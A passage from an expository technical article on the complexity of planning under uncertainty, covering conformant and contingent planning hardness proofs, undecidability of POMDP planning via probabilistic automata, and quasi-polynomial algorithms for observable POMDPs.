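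The same search works for conformant planning if the midpoints are beliefs. A belief needs one bit for every state, so with 20 facts it takes 1,048,576 bits, or 128 kilobytes. The search also stores one belief for each halving, and there are about a million halvings instead of 20, so the total is roughly 137 gigabytes. This memory is exponential in the number of facts, which puts conformant planning in EXPSPACE.

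### The watched cell

Proving that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-hard requires plans that simulate a machine with exponentially many tape cells. If the tape has 2¹⁰⁰ cells, a planning problem with facts for every cell would be far too long to write down. Rintanen's construction has facts for only one cell, the watched cell, and the planner has no information about which one it is.

The facts record the machine's internal state, the number of the cell under the head, the number of the watched cell and the symbol in the watched cell. Each cell number takes about 100 facts in binary, so a few hundred facts are enough for a tape of 2¹⁰⁰ cells. At the start, the watched cell may be any cell on the tape, and its symbol is whatever the machine's input puts there.

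There is one action for each combination of internal state and symbol. Choosing an action amounts to claiming that the head is reading that symbol. The action is possible only if the internal state matches and either the head is not on the watched cell or the watched cell contains the symbol. The action changes the internal state, moves the head and, if the head was on the watched cell, updates that cell's symbol.

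Rintanen's lecture slides show a short run in which a plan goes wrong. The first five actions match the symbols being read. The tape then begins 2, 3, 1, 3, and the head is on the second cell, which holds a 3, but the plan's next action is for reading a 2.

| Watched cell | Its symbol | Is the head there? | Is "read a 2" possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| 2 | 3 | yes | no |
| 3 | 1 | no | yes |
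| 4 | 3 | no | yes |

The mistake matters only if the second cell is the watched one. But a conformant plan has to work from every possible starting state, and in one of them the second cell is watched, so the plan is invalid. The same reasoning applies to every cell and every step, so a valid plan must simulate the whole machine correctly. The hidden clause in the proof for POMDPs works the same way.

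Each state describes only one cell, but the planner's belief contains a state for each cell that might be watched, so together the states record the entire tape. A problem with a few hundred facts can therefore require exponential memory.

All the actions in this construction are deterministic, so an unknown starting state alone makes conformant planning EXPSPACE-hard. If the starting state is also known, the problem is classical planning.

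Haslum and Jonsson had reached the same result by a different method, using regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, (a² or b²)² describes the four strings aaaa, aabb, bbaa and bbbb. With exponents written in binary, it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a pattern describes every string over its alphabet. Haslum and Jonsson translate the pattern into a device that reads a string letter by letter and may have several ways to match it. In the planning problem, each letter is an action, and the different ways to match are the action's uncertain effects. The goal is for the device to end in a non-accepting state whichever effects occur, so a plan is a string that the pattern doesn't describe, such as abab in the example. A plan therefore exists exactly when the pattern leaves out at least one string.

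### What branching adds

Rintanen measures the effect of branching with alternating Turing machines, whose rules may allow several next steps. Each internal state is labeled "there exists" or "for all". The machine accepts from a "there exists" state if at least one next step leads to acceptance, and from a "for all" state if every next step does. This is the same game as with quantified formulas, except that the players choose computation steps instead of values of variables.

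An ordinary program can determine whether such a machine accepts by listing all its configurations, then working backwards from the end to mark the accepting ones. A machine with m cells has on the order of 2ᵐ configurations, so this takes time exponential in the size of the machine's memory.

The reverse also holds, because an alternating machine can check a very long computation without storing it. The machine guesses the symbol in one cell at the last step, then the symbols in the neighbouring cells one step earlier that would produce it. A "for all" step picks one of these earlier guesses to check in the same way, and this repeats back to the start of the computation. The machine only has to store which cell and step it is checking. In 1981, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that alternating machines with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXP, and those with exponential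 memory solve exactly the problems in 2-EXP.

A planning problem with uncertain effects can encode one of these machines. For a "there exists" state, the problem has a separate action for each next step, and the planner chooses one. For a "for all" state, it has a single action whose outcome may be any of the next steps, and the plan branches on the outcome. A plan that always reaches the goal exists exactly when the machine accepts. If the planner sees everything, each cell of a polynomial-length tape can have its own facts, which makes the problem EXP-hard.

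The proof for partial observation combines branching with the watched cell. The planner can observe the internal state, the symbol just written and the direction the head moved, which together identify the step the machine took. It cannot observe the watched cell's position or contents. The plan can therefore simulate an alternating machine with exponential memory, so contingent planning is 2-EXP-hard. It is also in 2-EXP, because a program can treat each belief as a visible state and use a method for full observation. That takes time polynomial in the number of beliefs, which is 2 to the power 2ⁿ for n facts.

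The proof needs one more step to handle plans with loops. "Throw the die until it shows six" counts as a plan that succeeds with certainty, because the chance of never throwing a six is zero. But an alternating machine that runs forever does not accept, so a looping plan could reach the goal even when the machine does not accept. Rintanen rules this out by making the plan count its steps and fail if it takes too many.

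A counter of n + 1 binary digits is enough with full observation, and each digit can be a fact. With partial observation, the count may have to reach 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which takes about 2ⁿ digits, too many for each to be a fact. Rintanen therefore hides a watched digit as well. Adding 1 to a binary number changes one digit from 0 to 1 and all the digits to its right from 1 to 0. Before each step, the plan has to specify which digit changes from 0 to 1.

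For example, when the count goes from 0011 to 0100, the plan should announce the third digit from the right. If it announces the fourth, the third should already be 1 but is still 0, so the plan fails if the third digit is the watched one. If it announces the second, which is already 1, it fails if the second is watched. As with the tape, any digit could be the watched one, so the planner has to count correctly.

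### How long the plans become

Haslum and Jonsson show that a conformant plan for n facts never needs more than 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps. Without sensors, an action leads from each belief to exactly one belief, so a plan that returns to an earlier belief can leave out the steps in between.

Some plans do get about this long. A Turing machine with 2ᵐ cells can count in binary up to 2 to the power 2ᵐ before it accepts, and a plan that simulates the machine needs an action for every step. When m is 10, so that each cell's number has ten binary digits, the problem has a few dozen facts and its shortest plan has more than 10³⁰⁸ actions. A short program could print this plan one action at a time by running the machine, but it would need enough memory for the whole tape.

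Contingent plans can be even larger, depending on how we write them down. A plan that gives one action for each belief has at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ entries. The same plan can be exponentially larger when written as a tree with a separate branch for each sequence of observations. Exponential memory is enough to decide whether a conformant plan exists, even when the plan would not fit in that memory, because the program does not have to write the plan out.

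### What lowers the difficulty

Several restrictions make these problems easier, but limiting branching can make them harder. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists.

| Restriction | What the planner observes | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| actions have certain effects | everything | EXP-complete | in PSPACE |
| actions have certain effects | some facts | 2-EXP-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
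| actions have certain effects | nothing | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| effects are certain and the same in every state | nothing | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| plan has polynomial length | some facts or everything | 2-EXP- or EXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| plan has polynomial length | nothing | EXPSPACE-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |
| plan has at most k branch points, for a fixed k | everything | EXP-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

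The results for deterministic actions come from Rintanen. If every action has a single outcome, each starting state leads to only one state at each step, and observations only sort these states into different branches. With 1,000 possible starting states, the beliefs on all the branches together contain at most 1,000 states at any step. A program can store them all at the same time, so it does not need to search the branches as a game. This doesn't help a planner without sensors, because its plan has no branches.

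Conformant planning becomes easier if each action also has the same effect in every state where the planner can take it. "Unlock door 3" meets this condition, but the buttons of the four-state machine do not, since their effects depend on the state. Haslum and Jonsson show that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, however little the planner knows about the starting state. A program can store the combined effect of a long sequence of actions in polynomial memory, and no action increases the uncertainty. Rintanen's proof does not apply here because it needs actions that change the watched symbol only when the head is on the watched cell.

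Haslum and Jonsson get the same reduction if every fact is always known to be true, known to be false, or unknown and independent of the other facts. With ten doors, this allows only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible beliefs, compared with about 10³⁰⁸ sets of states. The beliefs in the watched-cell proof don't meet this condition, because the symbol depends on which cell is watched.

Planning is easier when the plan's length is limited, because a program can write down a proposed plan and check each possible outcome in turn, using polynomial memory. Haslum and Jonsson used this argument to place short conformant plans in PSPACE, and asked whether the problem was also PSPACE-hard. Bonet (2006), in *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning*, cites a 2002 result by Turner that the problem is complete for Σ₃ᵖ. This class corresponds to quantified formulas with only three blocks of quantifiers,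 "there exists", "for all" and "there exists". It lies inside PSPACE and is probably smaller. If a short plan may branch without limit, the number of blocks can grow with the length of the plan, and Turner found the problem to be PSPACE-complete.

A looser limit on plan length reduces the complexity less. In the probabilistic versions that Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues studied, the plan may run for exponentially many steps. Rintanen notes that planning is then EXP-complete with full observation, NEXP-complete with none and EXPSPACE-complete with partial observation. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in exponential time.

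### When the planner may look only a few times

Bonet studied plans with at most k branch points, where k is a fixed number. If the planner can see the whole state but may look only k times, it has to act blind between looks and keep track of a set of possible states. The problem is therefore EXPSPACE-complete, as hard as conformant planning, even though it is only EXP-complete when the planner may look after every step. Bonet's hardness proof assumes that looking is an action in the plan. If the plan must also have polynomial length, each extra look adds two blocks of quantifiers to the complexity class Bonet gives as an upper bound.

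A planner may also receive observations but be unable to act on them until the end. Bonet's example is a version of the game Mastermind in which the player must commit to all the guesses in advance, rather than choosing each one after seeing the answers to the earlier ones, as in the usual game. With three positions and three colours, numbered 0 to 2, the guesses 200, 210 and 221 always give enough information to work out the secret code.

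The goal in Mastermind is to know the code, which is a condition on the planner's belief and not on the state of the world. A fixed list of guesses can lead to many beliefs, depending on the answers, and each must identify the code. The planner must therefore track a set of beliefs, each of which is a set of states. Bonet proves that finding a fixed plan is complete for doubly exponential memory when goals and the conditions for actions may refer to what the planner knows, and that such plans can be triply exponential in length. If goals and conditions refer only to the state of the world, observations make no difference because a fixed plan never uses them, and the problem is EXPSPACE-complete as before.

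### Tasks that never end

Many tasks have no final goal state. A robot may have to keep an area clean indefinitely or deliver mail repeatedly. Rintanen shows in *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* that neither kind of task is harder than reaching a goal once. Both are in EXP with full observation and in 2-EXP with partial observation.

When the task is to stay in good states, the planner can again treat beliefs as states. A program lists all the beliefs that contain only good states, then removes those from which no action is sure to lead to a belief on the list. It repeats the removal until the list stops changing. The planner can stay in good states forever exactly when its starting belief is still on the list.

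Returning to a goal repeatedly is more complicated, because the set of possible states may not be enough to choose the next action. In one of Rintanen's examples, a system has three states, a, b and c, and the goal is to keep visiting b. One action swaps a and b, and the other swaps b and c. The planner gets no observations and all three states are possible at the start, so they remain possible whatever it does. If it only swaps b and c, a system that started in a never reaches b, but if it alternates the two actions, the system visits b repeatedly from every starting state.

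The right action changes during the plan even though the belief stays the same, so Rintanen's algorithm also records how many steps the plan will take to reach the goal from each possible state.

The same methods can handle cost limits, such as a maximum total cost for any ten successive actions. The program adds the last ten costs to the state and forbids any action that would break the limit. Rintanen explains that this works because a plan meets a worst-case limit if each possible run does, so a program can check the runs separately. An average cost, however, depends on all the runs together, each weighted by its probability.

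## Why is planning without a deadline undecidable?

The plans in the previous section also had no deadline, but a program could always decide whether such a plan existed. Those plans had to succeed with certainty, so there were only finitely many beliefs to consider. A planner that accepts some risk has to track probabilities, so there can be infinitely many beliefs.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that without a deadline, no program can decide for every planning problem with chance effects and every threshold whether some plan succeeds with a probability above the threshold. They had announced the result in 1999, and it settled a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open in 1987.

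The theorem applies when the planner has only probabilistic information about the state and the number of steps is not fixed in advance. Besides the probability of reaching a goal, Madani and colleagues cover total reward with and without discounting, average reward per step, and the avoidance of bad states. In each case, the undecidable question is whether some policy scores above a given number. Hidden information is essential to this result. As Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, a program can compute the highest probability of reaching a goal in polynomial time when the state is visible.

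### Probability as memory

The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of letters. Each letter moves it to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the letter and the current state. Some states are accepting, and the acceptance probability of a string is the chance that the automaton ends in one of them.

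This is a blind MDP under another name. The letters are the actions, the string is the plan and the accepting states are the goal. Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, makes the same identification. If π lists the starting probabilities, each action has a matrix M of transition probabilities, and f has a 1 for each goal state and a 0 for every other state, then the plan a₁, a₂, …, aₘ succeeds with probability

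π M(a₁) M(a₂) … M(aₘ) f.

The emptiness problem is to decide whether any string makes this number exceed a threshold λ. A program that could decide this for every POMDP could also decide it for every blind MDP, so it is enough to show that the emptiness problem is undecidable.

A three-state automaton shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts in "running" and reads binary digits. A 1 moves it to "win" with probability one half, a 0 moves it to "lose" with probability one half, and otherwise it keeps running. It never leaves "win" or "lose". The string 101 leads to "win" with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, which is the binary fraction 0.101. For any string, the probability of "win" is the string read as a binary fraction in this way, so the belief encodes the whole string, however long it is.

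Fijalkow uses this automaton in a short proof that starts from Post's correspondence problem. That problem gives a list of pairs of strings and asks whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, produces the same string in both rows. For example:

| Pair | Upper string | Lower string |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 101 |
| B | 10 | 00 |
| C | 011 | 11 |

The sequence A, C, B, C gives 101110011 in both rows. No program can decide for every list of pairs whether such a sequence exists.

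To turn this into planning, let each pair be an action. At the start, a coin that the planner cannot see decides whether the automaton will read the upper or the lower strings. If it reads the upper strings, the plan succeeds by reaching "win", and if it reads the lower strings, the plan succeeds by not reaching it. Let u and l be the binary fractions that the two rows spell out. The plan then succeeds with probability p = 1/2 + (u − l)/2, which is exactly one half when the rows match. (A small adjustment stops zeros at the end of a string from causing false matches.)

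A plan must succeed with probability at or above a threshold, but so far a match gives exactly one half and a mismatch may give more. So we run two independent copies of the automaton and count a plan as successful only if the first copy succeeds and the second fails. This has probability p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p is one half and lower otherwise. The plan A, C, B, C reaches 0.25, while A alone, with p = 0.4375, reaches only 0.246. A program that could decide whether some plan of at least one step succeeds with probability 1/4 or more would therefore solve Post's problem. Planning is also undecidable when the probability must be strictly above the threshold.

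Many authors credit the undecidability of the emptiness problem to Azaria Paz, whose 1971 book contains a proof. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) traces that proof to a 1969 paper by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, whom Paz credited.

### Checking a computation with coins

The proof from Post's problem depends on tiny differences. If the two rows differ only in their twentieth digit, the plan misses the threshold by less than one part in four trillion, which a planner might reasonably ignore. *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (Condon and Lipton, 1989) uses another construction, in which the best plan succeeds either almost always or almost never, and no program can determine which. Rote gives the construction in full, with the numbers used here.

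The proof starts from a counter machine, a simple computer with a finite list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. The machine can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, and check whether it is zero. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that two counters are enough to carry out any computation, so no program can always tell whether such a machine will halt.

The planner has to write out a computation that halts. For each step, the plan gives the machine's internal state and the values of both counters, with a value of 10 written as ten presses of the same button. The planning problem has finitely many states, which is enough to check that the computation starts and ends properly and that each change of internal state follows the instructions. But checking that a counter stays the same from one step to the next requires comparing the lengths of two blocks of presses, which finitely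 many states can't do because the counters can grow without limit.

This uses four coins, two that can produce the verdict "different" and two that can produce "same". A coin counts only if it lands heads every time.

| Coin | Verdict it supports | Number of flips | Blocks of 10 and 22 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | different | two per press in the first block | 20 |
| orange | different | two per press in the second block | 44 |
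| blue | same | one per press in either block | 32 |
| green | same | one per press in either block | 32 |

If only one side has a coin that lands heads on every flip, the test returns that side's verdict. Usually neither side has such a coin, and the test is undecided. When the blocks are equally long, all four coins are flipped the same number of times, so the two verdicts are equally likely. With blocks of 10 and 22 presses, the red coin lands heads on every flip with probability 1 in 2²⁰, but the chance that the blue or the green coin does is at most 1 in 2³¹, so "different" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "same".

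The same ratio holds for any two blocks of unequal length, because a further check catches small differences. The automaton tracks the remainder when the difference between the lengths is divided by 12, and outputs "different" at once unless that remainder is 0. Similar tests check that a counter has gone up or down by exactly 1.

The automaton runs these tests on every step of the computation. It records "correct" if all of them give "same", "incorrect" if all of them give "different", and nothing otherwise. Almost every pass therefore records nothing, so the plan has to repeat the computation many times. The plan succeeds at the first "correct" and fails if ten "incorrect" results come before it. For a true computation that halts, the two results are equally likely, so ten "incorrect" results come first with probability 1/1,024. With enough repetitions, the plan succeeds more than 99% of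 the time. If the machine never halts, every plan must contain an error in each pass and succeeds less than 1% of the time.

The coins have to be hidden because a planner that saw them could cheat, for example by ending a block while the blue coin had landed only heads and the red coin had already landed tails. Hiding them forces the planner to choose a block's length without knowing how the coins have landed.

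The plans are extremely long. Rote estimates that a computation of m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) repetitions, which is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for ten steps.

### How few states suffice

Proofs that use Post's problem need far fewer states than the very large automaton in Condon and Lipton's proof. Rote (2024) constructs a single blind MDP with seven states, six actions and fixed transition probabilities in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*. The only input is the planner's starting belief. No program can decide for every starting belief whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal state with probability above 1/7.

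So a planner could know the rules of this small world perfectly, and study them indefinitely, without finding a general method. The undecidability comes from the digits of the starting probabilities, which encode the instance of Post's problem. If these probabilities were limited to ten decimal places, there would be finitely many starting beliefs, and a program with a stored list of answers would handle them all, even if nobody knew how to write that list.

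Six states are enough for undecidability if each final state may have its own payoff between 0 and 1. Volker Claus showed in 1981 that the problem is decidable for two states. The cases of three, four and five states remain open, and Rote expects that proving any of them undecidable would need a completely different approach. With only two actions, the smallest construction has 18 states if the transition probabilities are part of the input and 28 if they are fixed.

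A method that Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj published in 2010 removes the dependence on tiny differences in these small problems too. It turns any plan with a success probability slightly above one half into one that almost always succeeds. In each round, a hidden coin flip assigns the planner to a winning or a losing side, and the planner carries out the original plan n times. The planner wins if it is on the winning side and all n attempts succeed, and loses if it is on the losing side and all n fail. Any other result starts a new round.

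If the original plan succeeds 51% of the time and n is 100, a win is (0.51/0.49)¹⁰⁰, or about 55, times as likely as a loss. Only about one round in 3 × 10²⁹ ends in a win or a loss, but with no deadline the planner can wait. If no plan in the original problem succeeds more than half the time, a loss is at least as likely as a win, so the planner wins at most half the time. Fijalkow concludes that no program can distinguish problems where the probability of success can get arbitrarily close to 1 from those where it never exceeds one half. Rote gets such a gap with 15 states, although the transition probabilities then vary with the input.

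### Exact thresholds, estimates and good plans

Deciding whether a plan can beat an exact threshold is a different problem from estimating the best possible score, and a planner that can find a good plan may not need to solve either. Decidability also depends on whether later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

| Task | With discounting | Without discounting, for reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|
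| decide whether some plan scores above c | undecidable | undecidable |
| compute the best score to within a chosen error | possible | impossible in general |
| find a plan within a chosen error of the best | possible | a search finds one, but no program can always tell when it has |

With discounting, a program can ignore the distant future. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, all the rewards after the first n steps add up to at most

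γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + … = γⁿ / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.95 and n = 149, this is 20 × 0.95¹⁴⁹, or about 0.0096. Finding the best policy for 149 steps therefore gives the best infinite-horizon score to within 0.01, and that policy scores less than 0.01 below the best. A discount factor of 0.99 requires 917 steps for the same accuracy, and 0.999 requires 11,508. These are planning problems with a deadline, so they are decidable but may take exponential time.

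The exact threshold problem stays undecidable with discounting because a discount shrinks a reward without changing its sign. Take a blind MDP and add an action "stop" that ends the task, earning 1 point in a goal state and losing 1 point in any other state. A plan that takes n steps and then stops has an expected reward of γⁿ(2p − 1), where p is its probability of being in a goal state. This reward is positive exactly when p is above one half. A program that could decide whether some plan has a positive expected reward would therefore solve the emptiness problem.

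The difficulty arises only in a tie, when the best discounted score equals c exactly. A program can compute the score more and more precisely until it is clearly above or below c, but in a tie it will run forever. In the example with "stop", a tie occurs whenever no plan has p above one half, since the planner can always score 0 by never stopping.

Without discounting, a planner can't ignore the distant future, because a plan may do nothing useful for 10⁶⁰ steps and then succeed. Fijalkow and colleagues state that, as a consequence of Condon and Lipton's proof, no program can always tell problems where the best probability of reaching the goal is above 2/3 from problems where it is below 1/3. This remains true however close the two thresholds are to 1 and 0, so no program can guarantee a smaller error than the one half guaranteed by answering "50%" to every problem.

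A program can search for a good plan by going through all the plans of one step, then two steps, and so on, computing each plan's success probability exactly and keeping the best one so far. It will eventually find a plan as close to the best possible as desired, but it has no general way to tell how much better longer plans could do. After a year of searching, its best plan might succeed 60% of the time, and it could not in general rule out a longer plan that succeeds 99% of the time. No formula can be used to compute how far to search, because a program could then search up to that limit and stop, which would make the problem decidable.

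### Goals with probability 1

Several kinds of problem without a deadline are decidable, for reasons that follow from the proofs above. One is whether a planner can reach a goal with probability 1. A blind plan does so only if every path that could occur ends in the goal, so it is again enough to track the set of possible states. This problem is PSPACE-complete for blind MDPs (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2013, *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*) and is also decidable for POMDPs in general.

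Without a deadline, a planner can sometimes bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1 without ever reaching 1. Suppose that listening carries no penalty in the Tiger problem, and the planner's only goal is to open the right door once. If it waits until one side has two more reports than the other, it succeeds with probability 0.97. A lead of three gives 0.995 and a lead of five gives 0.9998, but no lead gives 1. The method of Gimbert and Oualhadj shows that no algorithm can decide, in general, whether a planner can get arbitrarily close to certain success.

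The same distinction affects tasks that never end. Chatterjee and Chmelík study planners that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and must achieve a high long-run average with probability 1.

| Required long-run average | Planner with finite memory | Planner with unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the maximum | EXP-complete | undecidable |
| above a fixed level below 1 | undecidable | undecidable |

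A planner with unlimited memory can repeat a task with ever longer and more reliable plans, so that failures become rarer and the average approaches 1. To decide whether this is possible, a program would have to determine whether the plans can become arbitrarily reliable.

### Worlds that limit the loss of information

Knowing the set of possible states is not always enough, even for goals that must be reached with probability 1. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states and no informative signals. The system is certain to reach the second state eventually, but the planner never learns when. The chance that the system has never left the first state shrinks to zero, but the set of possible states stays the same, so the planner cannot tell from the set alone whether the system will avoid the second state.

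Belly and colleagues attribute such failures to the planner's gradual and unlimited loss of information. They study POMDPs in which the planner is certain to learn the exact state again and again, whatever it does. One example is a system that resets at random and signals each reset. Each time the planner learns the state, it assigns that state probability 1, and its earlier probabilities no longer matter. For many long-run goals, a program can then analyse sets of possible states to decide whether the planner can succeed with probability 1.

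The wait between these moments can be long. In one of the paper's examples, with n + 2 states, the planner needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps to learn the state, which is 1,023 steps for 12 states. Planning to a deadline also remains hard in these problems, and the same condition does not make games against an opponent decidable.

The exact algorithm outperformed three standard deep-learning methods on a version of the Tiger problem that reveals the state from time to time. The deep-learning methods were trained for only 10,000 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well learning could do with more training.

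Fijalkow and colleagues found a class of POMDPs for which a program can approximate, as closely as desired, the best probability of reaching a goal. In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once a planner learns the state, it therefore knows it from then on, and the number of states it considers possible never grows. The automata in the undecidability proofs break this condition because their coin flips move them to different states without any observation showing which.

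The Tiger problem belongs to the class if opening a door ends the game. The original version does not, because the planner loses track of the tiger each time it opens a door. Treating a patient who has one of several possible diseases also belongs to the class, if the disease does not change and the doctor can see everything else about the patient's condition. Symptoms may develop at random, and the doctor may never be sure of the disease, but what the doctor has learned about it stays true.

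The algorithm builds a tree of the beliefs that the planner could reach, and maintains a lower and an upper limit on the best success probability. A search through ever longer plans gives no upper limit. To get one, the algorithm has to deal with parts of the problem where the planner could stay forever. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that in these parts, either the planner can use its observations to tell groups of states apart with arbitrarily high confidence, or it can reach only finitely many beliefs. In both cases the algorithm can calculate what the planner would gain by waiting longer, and the gap between the two limits eventually falls below any chosen error.

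Avoiding bad states is easier to analyse than reaching a goal. According to Fijalkow and colleagues, a program can approximate, for any POMDP, the highest probability of avoiding bad states forever, but whether that probability exceeds a given threshold is undecidable.

### Conflicts that end

Madani and colleagues' theorem covers indefinite horizons as well as infinite ones. With an indefinite horizon, the task ends at a time that nobody has fixed in advance. The theorem can therefore apply to wars, sieges and negotiations, even though they all end. Whether it applies to a particular conflict depends on what the planner knows about its end.

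If a conflict has a known maximum number of steps, the planner has a deadline and the problem is decidable. If the conflict instead has at least a 5% chance of ending at each step, whatever the planner does, it lasts at most 20 steps on average, and its chance of lasting more than 149 steps is below 1 in 2,000. A constant 5% chance is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.95, as Kaelbling and colleagues describe. A program can then estimate the best score as closely as needed, and only exact ties remain undecidable.

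For even an estimate to be impossible in general, the planner must be able to prolong the conflict indefinitely and without penalty. Condon and Lipton's proof relies on this freedom. At a billion repetitions per second, the plan for a ten-step computation would take more than 10³⁴ times the age of the universe. Real conflicts allow far less time, so the relevant difficulty for them is planning to a deadline.

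## Do good sensors and nearly best plans make the problem tractable?

A planner rarely needs the best possible plan, and real sensors usually give it some information about the state. Together, these two facts reduce the time needed to plan to a deadline from exponential to quasi-polynomial, but neither alone is enough to make the problem manageable.

### Why nearly best plans are still hard to find

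Lusena and colleagues proved that, unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time program can guarantee an estimate of the best expected reward within any fixed percentage of the true value. They assumed a table encoding, a deadline and rewards that are never negative. The result excludes even a program that guarantees only that its estimate lies between 1% and 100% of the true value. The theorem is about estimating the reward rather than producing a policy because a policy that earns it may be too long for a polynomial-time program to print.

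For blind MDPs, the same result holds unless P = NP. The proof uses the hidden-clause problem without coins. With m = 100 clauses, the best success probability is 100% if the formula is satisfiable and at most 99% if it is not, a gap too small for a rough estimate to detect. Lusena and colleagues widen the gap by joining m² copies of the problem in a chain, each with a newly drawn hidden clause, and giving a reward only if the planner passes them all. The best success probability is still 100% for a satisfiable formula, but it falls to at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, for an unsatisfiable one. Any estimate with a fixed percentage error is then enough to distinguish the two cases.

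A planner that sees coin results may have only an exponentially small chance of failing in each round, so repetition alone is not enough. Lusena and colleagues therefore start from a theorem that Adi Shamir published in 1992, which implies that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into a game against coin flips that the best player wins either almost always or almost never. The planner first plays the game by setting variables, then has to repeat those values as the process goes through the formula clause by clause. It could cheat by changing a value between clauses, so the process keeps a hidden record of one randomly chosen variable. A planner that contradicts the record receives no reward in that round or any later one.

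The planner can gain at most 2n points in total by cheating, where n is the number of variables, but earns about one point per round by playing a winnable game honestly. Suppose there are 50 variables and 10,000 rounds, and the best player wins the game with probability either above 1,023/1,024 or below 1/1,024. The best expected reward is then either above 9,990 or below 110.

It is also impossible to guarantee a fixed error in points if rewards have no upper limit. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 turns an error of one point into an error of 0.001 on the original scale, so a program with a fixed error could reach any accuracy by scaling up the rewards. This argument fails if every reward must lie between 0 and 1. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi explain in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) that, with this limit, the 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis rules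 out only exponentially small errors, but that later proofs extended PSPACE-hardness to a constant error.

Limiting the planner's memory does not help. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can always find a memoryless policy that does at least as well as the average memoryless policy. In a compact encoding, estimating the best reward to within a fixed number of points is EXP-hard even when the planner sees the state. Because P and EXP are known to differ, this rules out a polynomial-time program without any unproved assumption, although the proof uses rewards with exponentially many digits.

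These are all worst-case results. Lusena and colleagues expect existing programs to find nearly best plans quickly on many inputs, but their theorems rule out a program that is guaranteed to do so on every input.

### Signals that make old history fade

One way to exclude the worst inputs is to require informative sensors. Golowich and colleagues use a condition called observability, which compares two planners with different beliefs about the same system. Each belief gives a forecast, a probability for every signal that the sensor could produce next. The distance between two beliefs, or between two forecasts, is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. A POMDP is observable with constant γ if, for every pair of beliefs,

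distance between the forecasts ≥ γ × distance between the beliefs.

In a blind MDP all forecasts are the same, so γ is 0. A perfect sensor has γ = 1. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2, because the random readings add the same amount to both forecasts and cancel.

Under this condition, a planner's old information gradually stops mattering. Suppose a tiger stays behind the left-hand door and two planners receive the same reports from a sensor with γ = 1/2. With two doors, the sensor is right 75% of the time, since half of its random reports are also correct. One planner starts with a probability of 0.9 that the tiger is on the left, and the other starts with 0.5.

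| "Left" reports minus "right" reports | Planner that starts at 0.9 | Planner that starts at 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.5000 | 0.4000 |
| 2 | 0.9878 | 0.9000 | 0.0878 |
| 4 | 0.9986 | 0.9878 | 0.0108 |
| 6 | 0.9998 | 0.9986 | 0.0012 |

This also happens when the state changes. Updating both beliefs for the same action cannot move them further apart. A misleading signal can move them apart, but on average signals bring them closer, because a planner with a wrong belief makes worse forecasts and corrects itself more. Earlier work had shown only that the difference shrinks polynomially, which would require the planner to remember more steps than the whole task contains. Golowich and colleagues proved that the difference shrinks exponentially on average, whatever policy the planner follows.

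Their algorithm therefore keeps only a window of recent actions and observations. It assumes that all states were equally likely when the window began, updates this belief with the contents of the window, and uses dynamic programming over all possible windows. For S states, A actions, O observations, H steps and a permitted loss of ε in total reward, the running time is at most

H × (O × A) to the power C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴,

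where C is a constant. For a fixed γ this is quasi-polynomial. The window grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, so each doubling of the horizon adds the same number of steps to it. The best policy may still depend on the entire history, but some policy that uses only the window is nearly as good.

The theorem places no restrictions on how actions change the state. Golowich and colleagues consider this important because an engineer can often add or improve sensors but may not be able to change how the system behaves.

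The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. The proof guarantees that the measure of disagreement shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ per step. At that rate, with γ = 1/2, the measure would take about 19 trillion steps to shrink to a third. The tiger example shows that beliefs can converge much faster than the proof guarantees.

### Why the algorithm is not polynomial

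Golowich and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound of about K to the power log K on the time needed to plan in observable POMDPs, where K measures the size of the problem. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that no algorithm solves 3SAT (SAT with at most three variables in each clause) with n variables in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, so the lower bound no longer has support.

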